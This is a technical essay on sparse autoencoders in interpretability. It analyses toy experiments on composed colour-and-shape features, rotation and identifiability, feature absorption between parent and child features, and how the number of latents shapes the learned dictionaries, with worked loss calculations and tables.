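Anders and colleagues pointed out that their data were unusual because there were as many pairs as features, four of each. The pairs are also fairly common compared with the features, since each pair occurs in a quarter of the vectors and each feature in half. With ten colours and ten shapes, there would be 20 features and 100 pairs. Each feature would occur in a tenth of the vectors, but each pair in only a hundredth.

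They expected SAEs to recover the true features once the pairs became rare enough, and wanted to know how rare that was, but did not test this in the post. In a later comment, Anders reported that larger dictionaries trained on larger sets of features seemed to get stuck less often, but called the results preliminary and gave no numbers. Another reader mentioned an earlier toy experiment by Lee Sharkey and colleagues, with many more features and dimensions, in which some settings had reconstructed the original data perfectly.

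The toy model differs from a language model in more than size. The post lists four properties that its authors believe natural-language features have: they outnumber the model's dimensions, most are rare, some are far more common than others, and they occur in combination. In the experiment, the features outnumbered the dimensions and occurred in combination, but they were not rare, and all four were equally common. The experiment therefore could not test Till's prediction that an SAE would drop a rare feature to make room for a frequent pair. Till made the same point in the comments and suggested varying the features' frequencies and correlations and the size of the dictionary.

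They also did not vary how strongly a particular colour goes with a particular shape. Their set-up allows this, by raising the probability of one pair and lowering the probabilities of the others that share a feature with it, but they left it for later work, along with Zipf-like frequencies (where a few features are very common and most are rare), more than two sets, and superposition messier than opposed pairs. Penalising the cosine similarity between latents, as Till had proposed, did not help in this model. Anders was also cautious about the success of the larger experiment by Sharkey and colleagues, because most of its measures were averages over all features. If a few features nearly always occurred together and rarely with anything else, an SAE might still merge them without much effect on the average.

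## Did that experiment show a fault in the autoencoder or in the data?

Readers disputed the result in the comments under *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*. Ali Shehper thought the SAEs had succeeded, because nothing in their training data marked the colours and shapes as the right directions. Another commenter, whom Anders addressed as Lawrence, thought the data did favour certain directions, but not the ones the experimenters had in mind. Till pointed to a problem with training, because many runs had missed even the solution that the loss favours. Better toy data would address Shehper's and Lawrence's points, but even perfect data would not address Till's.

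### Do the hidden vectors reveal the true directions?

Shehper argues that two perpendicular arrows can describe every point in the plane containing red and triangle, but so can the same arrows turned by any angle. The experimenters called one such pair "red" and "triangle", then trained the SAEs only on hidden vectors, which don't carry those labels. Most of the SAEs learned two pairs of opposite directions, with the pairs at right angles to each other. This is the arrangement of the true features turned by 45 degrees, and Shehper saw no reason to expect anything closer to the original choice.

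Shehper also doubted that an extra term in the loss would help. The experimenters' attempt to penalise cosine similarity between latents supports this doubt. Rotating the cross by 45 degrees leaves the angles between its latents unchanged, so the penalty is the same for both orientations.

To check the argument, Shehper suggested plotting the hidden vectors and looking for preferred directions. If the network stores the features as a perfect cross with arms of length 1, the shape of the plot depends on the amplitudes. With identical amplitudes, the points form an X whose arms lie halfway between the arms of the cross. With independent amplitudes, they fill a square whose sides are parallel to the arms of the cross. Neither shape looks the same from every angle, so both data sets have preferred directions.

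When the amplitudes are identical, these directions are the pairs. An experimenter could have generated exactly the same X from four features, "red triangle", "red circle", "blue triangle" and "blue circle", with one active at a time. No method given only the points could determine which set of features produced them. Shehper suggested, without formalising the argument, that a different basis could have generated the same data, and this is right for identical amplitudes.

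When the amplitudes are independent, the square of data points does contain information about which axes the experimenters chose, but the L1 penalty doesn't use it. A point's position along the colour axis tells you nothing about its position along the shape axis, whereas its position along one diagonal can tell you about its position along the other. For example, a point in the far corner of the square is as far as possible along one diagonal, so it must be at zero on the other. The true axes are the only perpendicular pair for which the two positions are independent. Independent component analysis, an older method for separating mixed signals, uses this kind of information.

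### Why the penalty prefers the diagonals

Lawrence argued that the diagonals are the data's principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, and that an SAE tends to learn these because they allow smaller activations. For identical amplitudes, this is the 29% saving calculated earlier. Lawrence derived it by assuming that weight decay keeps the encoder and decoder weights the same size. The experimenters instead fixed the decoder columns at length 1, but the saving is the same. Lawrence added that the same tendency is roughly why researchers expect an L1 penalty to recover true features.

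The claim about activations is correct, but the one about principal components is wrong. With identical amplitudes, the average squared position along the colour axis is 1/3. Along a diagonal, half of the points lie at √2 times their amplitude from the centre and the other half at zero, so the average squared position is also 1/3. The variance is 1/3 in every direction for the independent amplitudes too, so the preference between the axes and the diagonals comes from the penalty, not from the variance of the data.

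The penalty can be worked out for every angle in between, which neither the post nor its comments attempted. Take four latents of length 1 in opposed perpendicular pairs, and turn this cross by an angle φ from the true features. At any angle, an encoder that points the same way as the decoder and has no bias reconstructs every hidden vector exactly. Reconstruction error therefore plays no part in the choice, and only the total activation matters. For angles from 0 to 45 degrees, the averages are:

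$$T_{\text{identical}} = \cos\varphi, \qquad T_{\text{independent}} = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\varphi + \frac{1}{3\cos\varphi}, \qquad T_{\text{one-hot}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\cos\varphi + \sin\varphi)$$

At 45 degrees with independent amplitudes, each pair needs √2 times the larger amplitude, as in the earlier calculation. The larger of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 2/3, so the average total is √2 × 2/3 ≈ 0.943.

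| Angle from the true features | All pairs, identical amplitudes | All pairs, independent amplitudes | 75% one-hot, identical amplitudes | 75% one-hot, independent amplitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 15° | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

When every vector contains a pair, aligning with the true features gives the highest total loss in both cases. The loss falls steadily from 0 to 45 degrees, so a cross that starts anywhere in between can reach the diagonals without its loss rising. This may be why almost every setting produced clean diagonals when the amplitudes were independent, even though the diagonals lowered the loss by only 6%.

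Anders accepted Lawrence's criticism. He wrote that the biggest problem with the identical-amplitude data was that its actual features were not the ones he had claimed, so the SAE wasn't really learning composed features. In hindsight, he would have gone straight to the experiment with independent amplitudes, whose result had surprised him when he wrote the post. After a month of trying to build better data, he no longer thought two sets of one-hot features were the best way to study the question.

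### When features also appear alone

Lawrence's comment covered only the data in which every vector contains a colour and a shape. One-hot vectors reverse the preference, with an average total of 0.5 for the true features and 0.707 for the diagonals. If a share *p* of the vectors are one-hot and the rest are pairs with independent amplitudes, the two dictionaries need the same total when

$$(1-p)\times 1 + 0.5\,p = (1-p)\times 0.943 + 0.707\,p$$

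This gives *p* ≈ 0.22, the share quoted earlier. With identical amplitudes, the diagonals need a total activation of 0.707 for both pairs and single features, so the condition is 1 − 0.5*p* = 0.707, which gives *p* ≈ 0.59. In each case, the penalty favours the true features when *p* is above the threshold and the diagonals when it is below.

The data with 75% one-hot vectors are well above the break-even share, but some runs still learned pairs. At some settings, one of these runs had the lowest loss of the five, so none of the five had reached the dictionary that would have had lower loss. If the SAE is at fault here, the fault is in how it trains.

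A local minimum is one possible cause, but the last column of the table is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. With independent amplitudes, a cross on the diagonals can turn towards the true features and lower its total activation at every step. With identical amplitudes, its total activation would have to rise from 0.71 to 0.73 before falling to 0.63, so it could get trapped. For the runs that learned pairs in the published experiment, the sparsity penalty may therefore have been too weak to turn the latents, particularly at λ = 0.01, or the latents may not have formed a cross that could turn as a unit. For example, two latents might have pointed in almost the same direction, leaving the others to cover the rest of the plane.

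Till had noticed the same kind of failure on the identical-amplitude pairs, and distinguished it from the problem in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, where the objective rewards the wrong dictionary.

### Would a more exact calculation change the verdict?

The break-even shares of 22% and 59% assume perfect reconstruction, but real SAEs shrink their activations. The loss that Anders and colleagues used makes the shrinkage uneven because it divides the squared error by the squared length of the vector. For a vector of length *r* along a single latent, the best activation is *r* − λ*r*²/2. At λ = 0.3, a vector of length 1 shrinks by 15% and a vector of length 0.5 shrinks by 7.5%.

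Including this effect changes the break-even shares slightly, as shown below for several of the λ values in the experiment. The calculation uses the best value for each activation, which a one-layer encoder can only approximate.

| λ | Independent amplitudes | Identical amplitudes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 22% | 59% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 58% |
| 0.3 | 22% | 57% |
| 1 | 14% | 50% |

As the penalty λ increases, the true features reach the lower loss at a smaller share of one-hot vectors. When 75% of the vectors are one-hot, the true features have the lower loss at every λ tested.

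The network might also have stored the features with arms of different lengths, or with axes that weren't at right angles. Shortening all four arms by the same factor would change nothing, because both totals would shrink equally. If the shape arms were only 80% as long as the colour arms, the break-even share for independent amplitudes would be 20% instead of 22%. Tilting the colour axis towards the shape axis would raise the break-even share, but slowly. For the pairs to have the lower total at 75% one-hot, the two axes would have to lie within about 20 degrees of each other. Red and triangle would then have almost the same direction, so the network could hardly restore them separately, as it was trained to do.

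### Is a rotated dictionary a failure?

Shehper thought it might not matter that the SAE failed to learn the original directions, as long as it could represent all four. Till had worried that an SAE would leave a feature out altogether, and these SAEs had left out none. Anders agreed that this was promising, although the data had no rare feature for the SAEs to drop.

In the toy model, a reader of the dictionary can undo the rotation. Half of "red triangle" plus half of "red circle" gives red, because triangle and circle cancel. Anders doubted it would be this simple in language models. He imagined a dictionary with separate latents for "the" in contexts A, B and C, and said he didn't know how to recover "the" from them.

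Simple algebra supports him when the contexts have separate, perpendicular directions. Suppose the three latents are *t* + *a*, *t* + *b* and *t* + *c*, where *t* is the direction for "the" and *a*, *b* and *c* are the context directions. Any weighted sum of them that removes *a*, *b* and *c* must give each latent a weight of zero, which removes *t* as well, so *t* can't be recovered from these three latents. It can be recovered if the dictionary also has a latent for one of the contexts alone, since subtracting *a* from *t* + *a* leaves *t*. But Anders wasn't sure that "the" is a real feature of language models, and Shehper also thought the case of large models needed more thought.

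Shehper treats the directions as the experimenters' choice, but the toy network uses them too. Its final step reads red along the red arrow and triangle along the triangle arrow. Anyone who could see the weights in that step would know which directions the network uses, but the SAE's training data did not include those weights.

Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025) raises this as a general objection to decomposing activations one layer at a time. It argues that such methods are likely to find features that describe the statistics of the activations, which need not be the features the model's computations use. In a reply under the post, a defender of this argument granted that someone could notice that a space splits into separate parts. That would not settle whether the model treats the parts separately or uses the combinations.

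The colour-and-shape network's only task was to compress its features, but its SAEs still learned different directions from the network's. Compressing features is therefore not enough to guarantee that an SAE's features match the network's, and it also matters which features occur together. This result is an exception to the suggestion in *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* that the two sets of features naturally match in toy models of superposition because the network only has to compress its features.

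### Features that never appear apart

Sometimes no SAE could find the true features, because the data don't determine them. Suppose red and triangle always occur together with the same strength *A*. They then add *A*(*r* + *t*) to the activation vector, where *r* and *t* are their directions. Adding any vector *w* to red's direction and subtracting it from triangle's leaves every activation vector in the data unchanged, since (*r* + *w*) + (*t* − *w*) = *r* + *t*. An SAE trained on these vectors therefore cannot distinguish *r* from *r* + *w*. Sparsity does not help either, because a single latent along *r* + *t* reconstructs the input exactly and needs less activation than two separate ones.

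Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data would be enough to determine it. Zhao (2026), in the deep learning theory monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*, states that if two true features always occur together, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without additional assumptions. One assumption that can help is that the features' strengths vary independently and are never negative. If red and triangle always occur together but meet this assumption, the inputs fill the quarter-plane between *r* and *t*. Two latents with non-negative activations can reconstruct all of these inputs only if they point along the quarter-plane's edges or outside them, and pointing along the edges needs the least activation. An SAE with two latents that reaches its optimum at a low λ would therefore learn directions very close to *r* and *t*.

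In the colour-and-shape data, red appears with both triangle and circle, so the data contain red without triangle. Except in the one-hot version, red never appears without a shape. When the amplitudes are identical, this is enough to make the true features unidentifiable, because four features that never occur together would produce the same X.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) defines identifiability more strictly, as a property of the SAE itself. An SAE is identifiable if perfect reconstruction guarantees that it has recovered the true features, apart from their order and any unused latents. The toy SAEs don't meet this definition on any version of the data, because a cross at any angle reconstructs the data perfectly. The paper proves that SAEs meet it when the true features are extremely sparse, but each colour and shape in the all-pairs data occurs in half of the vectors.

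Zhao gives a similar explanation for why sparser data help. If two coordinates are always used together, rotating them may leave the reconstruction just as good. If most examples use one coordinate at a time, most rotations make the code less sparse, so the penalty singles out the original coordinates. The table of angles shows the same pattern. At 75% one-hot, rotating the cross 15 degrees away from the true features raises the total activation from 0.63 to about 0.7, whereas the same rotation lowers it when the data are all pairs.

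The recovery guarantees in classical sparse coding theory usually require low coherence, meaning that no two feature directions are nearly the same or nearly opposite. Red and blue are exactly opposite in the toy network, so its coherence is 1, the highest possible value. The SAE can still tell them apart because its activations can't be negative, but the guarantees don't cover this case. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says it is poorly understood whether the dictionaries that SAEs learn meet such conditions. It also argues that the usual near-linear encoder is probably not expressive enough to find the solutions that the classical theory covers.

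## How often must two features occur together?

In the colour-and-shape data, each feature appears with more than one partner. Red appears with triangle and circle, and triangle appears with red and blue. In many pairs of related language features, one implies the other but not the reverse. The word "short" always starts with S, but most words that start with S are not "short". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied such pairs in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the language model Gemma 2 2B. One latent seemed to detect words that start with S, but it stayed off for "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead, and its decoder direction included a small component of the "starts with S" direction. Switching this latent off damaged the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S"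 component from the latent, switching it off had no significant effect.

They named this feature absorption and suspected it happens because the two features occur together. They tested the idea on synthetic data, first in the post *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* and then in the paper.

### A child that never fires without its parent

The data have four perpendicular features of length 1 in a 50-dimensional space, each with strength 1 when active. Feature 0 fires on 25% of inputs, and features 1, 2 and 3 fire on 5% each. The SAE has four latents, separate encoder and decoder weights, and an L1 penalty, and it trains on 100 million vectors. Because there are as many latents as features and no superposition, interference between features cannot explain a wrong dictionary.

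When the four features fired independently, the SAE learned one latent for each, with both encoder and decoder pointing along the true feature. Feature 0 is common enough that it was also active in a quarter of feature 1's firings, so some co-occurrence does no visible harm.

Chanin and colleagues then let feature 1 fire only when feature 0 did, and kept feature 1's overall rate at 5%. This makes feature 0 the parent and feature 1 the child, as "starts with S" is the parent of "short". The child fires one in five times that the parent does. When the parent fired alone, its latent fired at 1.42 / √2 ≈ 0.99. When both features fired, the parent's latent did not fire, and the child's latent fired at 1.42, close to √2, because its decoder had learned the sum of the two directions. Features 2 and 3 each still had a correct latent.

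The example from *Broken Latents* comes from this experiment. The parent latent's decoder row looked right, but the latent missed 20% of the inputs that contain feature 0. The same pattern appeared with ten features represented in nine dimensions, at λ = 0.03, and in an SAE that limits the number of active latents instead of using an L1 penalty.

Chanin and colleagues also proved that absorption lowers the loss. Their proof uses a number δ that runs from 0 (separate latents) to 1 (full absorption). Write *f*₀ for the parent's direction and *f*₁ for the child's. The parent latent has encoder *f*₀ − δ*f*₁ and decoder *f*₀, while the child latent has encoder *f*₁ and decoder *f*₁ + δ*f*₀. On an input with both features, the parent latent fires at 1 − δ and the child latent at 1, and the reconstruction is exact for every δ:

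$$(1-\delta)f_0 + (f_1 + \delta f_0) = f_0 + f_1$$

The activations add up to 2 − δ, so the penalty falls as δ rises. But this sum assumes the child's decoder column can grow longer than 1, which the usual unit-length rule forbids. If the column is scaled back to length 1, the total becomes 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²). This still falls as δ rises from 0 to 1, but it ends at 1.41 instead of 1, so the saving is 59% of the one in the proof. The conclusion still holds for any λ above zero, as long as the child never fires alone.

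### What separates this case from colours and shapes

The child in this experiment has only one partner, so a single latent for their sum covers every case where the child fires. The child's latent is also still an accurate detector, since it fires exactly when feature 1 is present. The parent's latent is misleading, because its apparent meaning has exceptions that its typical inputs don't reveal.

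This mixing is easier to undo than the mixing Anders imagined for "the", where every latent combined the word with some context. Here the parent latent's decoder is still *f*₀, so subtracting it from *f*₀ + *f*₁ leaves *f*₁, though the reader would have to know which two latents to compare.

When the strengths are fixed, Shehper's objection to the colour-and-shape result also applies here, since two features along *f*₀ and *f*₀ + *f*₁ that never occur together would produce the same data. Later versions of the experiment are stronger evidence of a mistake, because varying the parent's strength or letting the child fire alone leaves some trace of the separate parts in the data.

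### When the parent's strength varies

Chanin and colleagues next let the strength of feature 0 vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, and kept the child feature dependent on the parent. They ran this version twice, once for the post and once for the paper. The paper calls 0.1 the variance, which would mean a much wider spread, but the post calls it the standard deviation, which fits the results better.

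| Strength of parent | Strength of child | Post: parent latent | Post: child latent | Paper: parent latent | Paper: child latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.14 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.37 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.37 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.37 | 0 | 1.26 |

The child latent fires at almost the same level whatever the parent's strength, so it adds a nearly fixed amount of the parent's direction. The parent latent fires weakly to supply the rest. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. In the paper's run, the child latent has unit length, fires at 1.27 and adds 1 of the child's direction, so it must also add about 0.78 of the parent's. The parent latent then has to supply 0.22 when the parent's strength is 1.00, 0.12 when it is 0.90 and nothing when it is 0.75. These values match the table.

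The size of the dose follows from a trade-off. A larger dose saves penalty, but it overshoots whenever the parent is weaker than the dose. If *m* is the dose and *a* the parent's strength, the cost of an input with both features is approximately

$$\lambda\left(\sqrt{1+m^2} + \mathbb{E}[\max(0,\,a-m)]\right) + \mathbb{E}[\max(0,\,m-a)^2]$$

where 𝔼 is the average over inputs. For normally distributed strengths, this is lowest at *m* ≈ 0.80 when λ = 0.005, which predicts activations of 1.28 and 0.20 at full strength. The description of the set-up gives λ as 0.00003, and the best dose would then be about 0.65, with activations of 1.19 and 0.35. The results fit 0.005, which is also the value that *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* gives for a later run, so the smaller number is probably not the one these runs used.

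With a dose of 0.78 and a spread of 0.1, the parent latent fails to fire on only about 1.5% of the inputs that contain both features. On the rest, it fires at roughly a fifth of its normal strength. Chanin and colleagues counted absorption in language models only where the main latents did not fire at all, and they acknowledge that this probably underestimates how common absorption is.

### When the child sometimes fires alone

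Suppose now that the child occasionally appears without its parent. The SAE still has two latents for the pair, and no spare. If it uses them for the parent and the sum, each input with both features costs 0.586λ − λ²/4 less than with separate latents, as in the calculation for Till's argument. But the child alone has no latent of its own. The latent for the sum has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the child's direction, so its best activation there is 0.71 − λ/2, and about half of the child's squared length goes missing. Each solo firing costs 0.5 − 0.293λ more than it would with separate latents. The parent alone costs the same either way, so the conjunction has the lower loss when

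$$\frac{P(\text{child alone})}{P(\text{both})} < \frac{0.586\lambda - \lambda^2/4}{0.5 - 0.293\lambda}$$

At λ = 0.01, separate latents have lower loss than a conjunction latent once the child occurs alone in more than about 1% of its firings. This threshold rises to 11% at λ = 0.1 and 39% at λ = 0.5. In the run with independent features, the child was alone in 75% of its firings, so the conjunction latent could have had lower loss only with λ above about 1.3.

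This compares two complete dictionaries, but the SAE can also stop in between, with δ somewhere from 0 to 1. Making the child's decoder lean slightly towards the parent saves penalty in proportion to δ on every input with both features. The error it adds when the child is alone grows with δ². For small enough δ the saving is always larger, so the loss never favours perfectly separate latents if the two features ever occur together. The best δ is roughly

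$$\delta \approx \frac{\lambda}{2}\cdot\frac{P(\text{both})}{P(\text{child alone})}$$

as long as the result is small. For the independent features at λ = 0.005 it is below 0.001, which nobody would notice in a table of cosine similarities.

Allowing mixtures also changes the point at which the parent latent stops firing on inputs with both features. The right-hand column below gives the limit for the best δ. For small λ, it is half the limit from comparing the two complete dictionaries.

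| λ | Conjunction beats separate latents if the child is alone in fewer than | Parent latent goes silent, with the best mixture, if the child is alone in fewer than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.6% of its firings | 0.3% |
| 0.01 | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.02 | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 11% | 5.8% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 29% |

### The 95% runs

Chanin and colleagues tested this case by making feature 1 occur with feature 0 "95% of the time" and on its own the other 5%, with all strengths back at 1. At λ = 0.005 the absorption was mild. Every latent still fired when its feature was present, though the parent latent fired more weakly. When both features were present, the parent latent fired at 0.61 and the child latent at 1.07. When only the child was present, the child latent fired at 0.93. A repeat for the paper gave 0.67, 1.05 and 0.95 for these three values.

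Absorption was complete at λ = 0.02, a result reported only in the post. When both features were present, the parent latent was inactive and the child latent fired at 1.40. When only the child feature was present, the child latent fired at 0.70. These values match the formulas for a full conjunction, √2 − λ/2 and √½ − λ/2.

*Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* does not explain why the child latent's encoder reads some of the parent feature in this run, though it did not when the child never fired alone. The activations suggest that this is because the latent has to fire at two levels, 1.40 when both features are present and 0.70 when the child is alone, so the parent's presence must add 0.70 to its score. Weights of 0.70 on the parent and 1.40 on the child, with a bias of −0.70, produce both values and keep the latent off when the parent is alone. If the child never fires alone, the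 latent needs only one activation level, so its encoder doesn't have to read the parent. A hand-built absorbing latent in *looking for feature absorption automatically* also reads both features with a negative bias, so the pattern is not unique to this run.

The strength of the absorption is harder to explain. For a child that fires without its parent in 5% of its firings, the formula for complete dictionaries predicts a switch to a conjunction near λ = 0.045, but the SAE had already switched at less than half that penalty. The mild run also mixed the features too much. The table compares both runs with the lowest-loss solution, with mixtures allowed, for this child and for one that fires alone in 0.6% of its firings. Each cell gives the parent latent's activation and then the child latent's.

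| λ | Input | Reported in the post | Lowest loss, 5% alone | Lowest loss, 0.6% alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | both | 0.61, 1.07 | 0.95, 1.00 | 0.65, 1.06 |
| 0.005 | child alone | 0, 0.93 | 0, 1.00 | 0, 0.94 |
| 0.02 | both | 0, 1.40 | 0.82, 1.01 | 0, 1.40 |
| 0.02 | child alone | 0, 0.70 | 0, 0.98 | 0, 0.70 |

The 0.6% figure comes from a fit to the mild run, so its agreement with that run is weak evidence for it. But it also predicts complete absorption at λ = 0.02, as would any share below about 1.2%.

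The gap may come from how the code produced the 5%. The description could mean that 5% of the child's firings were solo, or that on 5% of inputs the child could fire without its parent, but only did so by chance. Under the second reading, if the child kept its usual 5% rate on those inputs and fired with its parent as often as before, nearly 4% of its firings would be solo. That is still too many to explain the results, so the code could account for the gap only if it made solo firings rarer than either reading suggests. Counting the solo firings in the training data would show whether it did.

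Training may also have stopped short of the lowest loss. A latent gets no gradient from inputs on which it is inactive, so once the parent latent is off for every input with both features, those inputs cannot turn it back on. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) study similar points where training can get stuck in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. In their simplest example, one latent covers two features at half strength and another never fires, and no small change to the encoder alone or the decoder alone lowers the loss. They also argue that hierarchies of features produce absorption as another such point. However, their analysis approximates the loss by counting only inputs with a single active feature, and the guarantee on that approximation is weak for these data. With four features, one of them active on 25% of inputs, their bound on the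 approximation's error is as large as the biggest squared error the SAE makes on any input.

A trap could account for the run at λ = 0.02, where the parent latent was silent. It fits the mild run less well, because in that run the parent latent still fired on inputs with both features and could learn from them. Two separate runs also ended with similar mixtures, as we would expect if both had reached a minimum of the loss.

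Intermediate mixtures explain why absorption sets in gradually, but they widen the gap at λ = 0.02. If the child fires alone 5% of the time, the best mixture silences the parent latent only when λ reaches about 0.085. A penalty about nine times stronger than stated would produce the observed mixing, but it would also shrink the parent latent's activation on the parent alone to about 0.91 at λ = 0.02, and the reported value is 0.98. This suggests, but does not prove, that the child fired alone less than 5% of the time.

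### Does absorption need a strict hierarchy?

In the post, Chanin and colleagues expected absorption wherever features co-occur. The paper narrowed the claim to hierarchies, in which the child never fires without its parent, and *Feature Hedging* (2025) states this as a requirement. In the 95% runs, however, the child sometimes fired alone and the parent latent still lost some or all of its response. The calculation suggests a difference of degree between strict hierarchies and those with exceptions. In a strict hierarchy, absorption does not increase reconstruction error, so it lowers the total loss at every λ. When the child sometimes fires alone, the amount of absorption depends on how rare those cases are compared with λ.

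Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, give an exact threshold for absorption that does not depend on the co-occurrence rate at all, but they use the word for something else. In their data each active child adds the parent's direction plus a private direction of length α, and absorption means that one parent latent replaces the children's latents. With *k* children active, separate child latents reconstruct the input exactly, while the parent latent alone leaves an error of α²*k*. If every active latent costs λ, whatever its activation, the parent alone is cheaper when

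$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

For α = 1, the threshold is 2 with two active children and approaches 1 with many. With one active child there is no threshold, because one latent is enough in either dictionary. On synthetic data, the formula predicted the switch point to within 15% in all 30 settings, but that test compared the losses of the two codes directly, without training an SAE. Zhang and colleagues also trained SAEs with a fixed limit on active latents, and 12 of 16 switched within one step of the predicted limit.

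Their threshold therefore does not predict when a latent for "starts with S" will fail to fire on the word "short". In that case the parent's latent survives but loses some of its inputs, and how many it loses depends on how often the child appears without the parent. A spelling rule has no exceptions, so the loss favours absorption at any sparsity penalty. The association between "sky" and "blue", which *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* also lists as a case of co-occurrence, has many exceptions. By the calculation above, at λ = 0.02 an SAE with no spare latent would merge the pair completely only if "sky" occurred without "blue" in fewer than about 1% of its firings.

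## How does the number of latents change the result?

The colour-and-shape and parent-and-child experiments gave the SAE exactly one latent for each true feature, which is possible only in a toy model. *Broken Latents* covers SAEs with spare latents and SAEs with too few. The SAE mixes features in both cases, but for different reasons. A spare latent lets it lower its sparsity penalty by learning a combination. With too few latents, mixing features lowers the squared error, and this happens even without a sparsity penalty.

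### Eight latents for four features

The first experiment used the four perpendicular features described earlier, each of which fires independently on 20% of inputs. The SAE had eight latents and separate encoder and decoder weights. Ideally it would learn one latent per feature and leave the other four inactive. It did learn a correct latent for each feature, but only two of the four spare latents died. A third duplicated one of the correct latents, and the fourth was a conjunction latent for features 0 and 1. When both features were present, this latent fired instead of the two single-feature latents.

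Features 0 and 1 are independent, and they occur together on 4% of inputs. An SAE with four latents handled independent features correctly, because a latent for a pair would have had to replace a latent for one of the features in it. With a spare latent, the SAE can add a conjunction latent and still keep one for each feature. When features have fixed strengths, this lowers the loss even if the two features occur together only by chance.

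Four features can form eleven combinations of two or more, so each of the four spare latents could have represented one. The table gives the average total activation for exact reconstruction, calculated from the firing probabilities with decoder columns of length 1.

| Latents in use | Average total activation | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 4: the four features | 0.800 | none |
| 5: the same, plus one pair | 0.777 | 2.9% |
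| 6: the same, plus two pairs with no feature in common | 0.753 | 5.9% |
| 8: the same, plus all four combinations of three of the features | 0.734 | 8.3% |
| 15: every feature and every combination | 0.674 | 15.7% |

The SAE in the experiment stopped at the second row. Eight latents are enough for the fourth row, where seven latents each represent one combination of three features, counting single features as combinations, and the eighth represents the last feature. The encoder described earlier, with a weight of −1 on each absent feature, makes exactly one of the seven fire at a time.

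At λ = 0.01, learning four conjunction latents instead of one would have lowered the loss by only about 0.0004 per input. The dead latents could not have changed anyway, because inactive latents get no gradient, which *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls feature starvation. The duplicate is also stable, because one latent firing at 1 has the same L1 penalty as two identical latents firing at 0.5 each.

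Large-scale training usually includes an extra loss term to revive dead latents. In a toy model like this one, other latents would already represent every true feature, so a revived latent could only learn duplicates or combinations.

We found one conjunction latent in a single trained SAE, and a different random seed might have produced none or several. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compares nine SAEs that differed only in their random seed. The share of latents with a match in another SAE fell as the SAEs got wider, so the result of a single run is least reliable when the SAE has many latents.

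Spare latents can also split something that isn't a combination of features. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) uses data from two clouds of points, centred on opposite vectors, with random noise in every direction. The ideal dictionary has one latent for each cloud, and an SAE with two latents learns it. With 1,000 latents, other dictionaries have a lower loss than the ideal one at every value of the penalty λ, so neither raising the penalty nor training on more data restores the two-latent answer. The extra latents here describe noise within a cloud, whereas the conjunction latent in *Broken Latents* describes two features that the experimenters put in the data.

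The experimenters thought an SAE was unlikely to have too many latents on a large language model but might on small models, such as networks that play games. Their warning about spare capacity therefore applies mainly to small networks, unless an SAE on a large model uses many latents for common features while still lacking latents for rare ones. Till argues that this can happen, with a frequent pair of features taking the latent of a rare one.

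### As many latents as features

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with two latents on two perpendicular features of strength 1. In one version, feature 2 fired on 20% of the inputs that contained feature 1 and on 10% of the others. In the other, they swapped the two rates, which made the features negatively correlated. Both SAEs recovered the two features, even though λ was only 0.001 in the positively correlated case.

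This agrees with the threshold worked out for parents and children. Feature 1 fires on a quarter of inputs, so in the positively correlated version both features fire on 5% of inputs and feature 2 fires alone on 7.5%, which is 60% of its firings. At λ = 0.001, a conjunction latent could replace feature 2's latent without raising the loss only if that share were near 0.1%. Moderate correlation is therefore harmless when every feature has a latent.

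### Five latents for twenty features

An SAE with too few latents has to leave some features out. *Broken Latents* tested which ones, using 20 perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. From feature 0 to feature 19, the firing probability rises linearly to 0.3, while the strength falls from 20 to 1. A five-latent SAE was expected to keep the features whose absence would add most to the squared error, measured as probability times squared strength. When the features were independent, it kept those five, features 4 to 8, and each had a clean latent.

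*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) turns this idea into a general model, in which training amounts to dividing a fixed number of latents among features to minimize the total loss, weighted by how often each feature occurs. The model assumes that features occupy perpendicular subspaces and that each latent serves one feature. The paper notes that absorption breaks these assumptions.

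The table shows the ranking, assuming the probabilities rise in steps of 0.015. This assumption reproduces the experimenters' order. The last column accounts for the decoder's offset, which can supply the average amount of a feature that has no latent. This reduces the expected squared error for that feature from *pa*² to *p*(1 − *p*)*a*².

| Feature | Probability *p* | Strength *a* | *pa*² | *p*(1 − *p*)*a*² |
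|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.060 | 17 | 17.3 | 16.3 |
| 4 | 0.075 | 16 | 19.2 | 17.8 |
| 5 | 0.090 | 15 | 20.3 | 18.4 |
| 6 | 0.105 | 14 | 20.6 | 18.4 |
| 7 | 0.120 | 13 | 20.3 | 17.8 |
| 8 | 0.135 | 12 | 19.4 | 16.8 |
| 9 | 0.150 | 11 | 18.2 | 15.4 |

Both columns pick features 4 to 8, but they disagree about which feature comes next.

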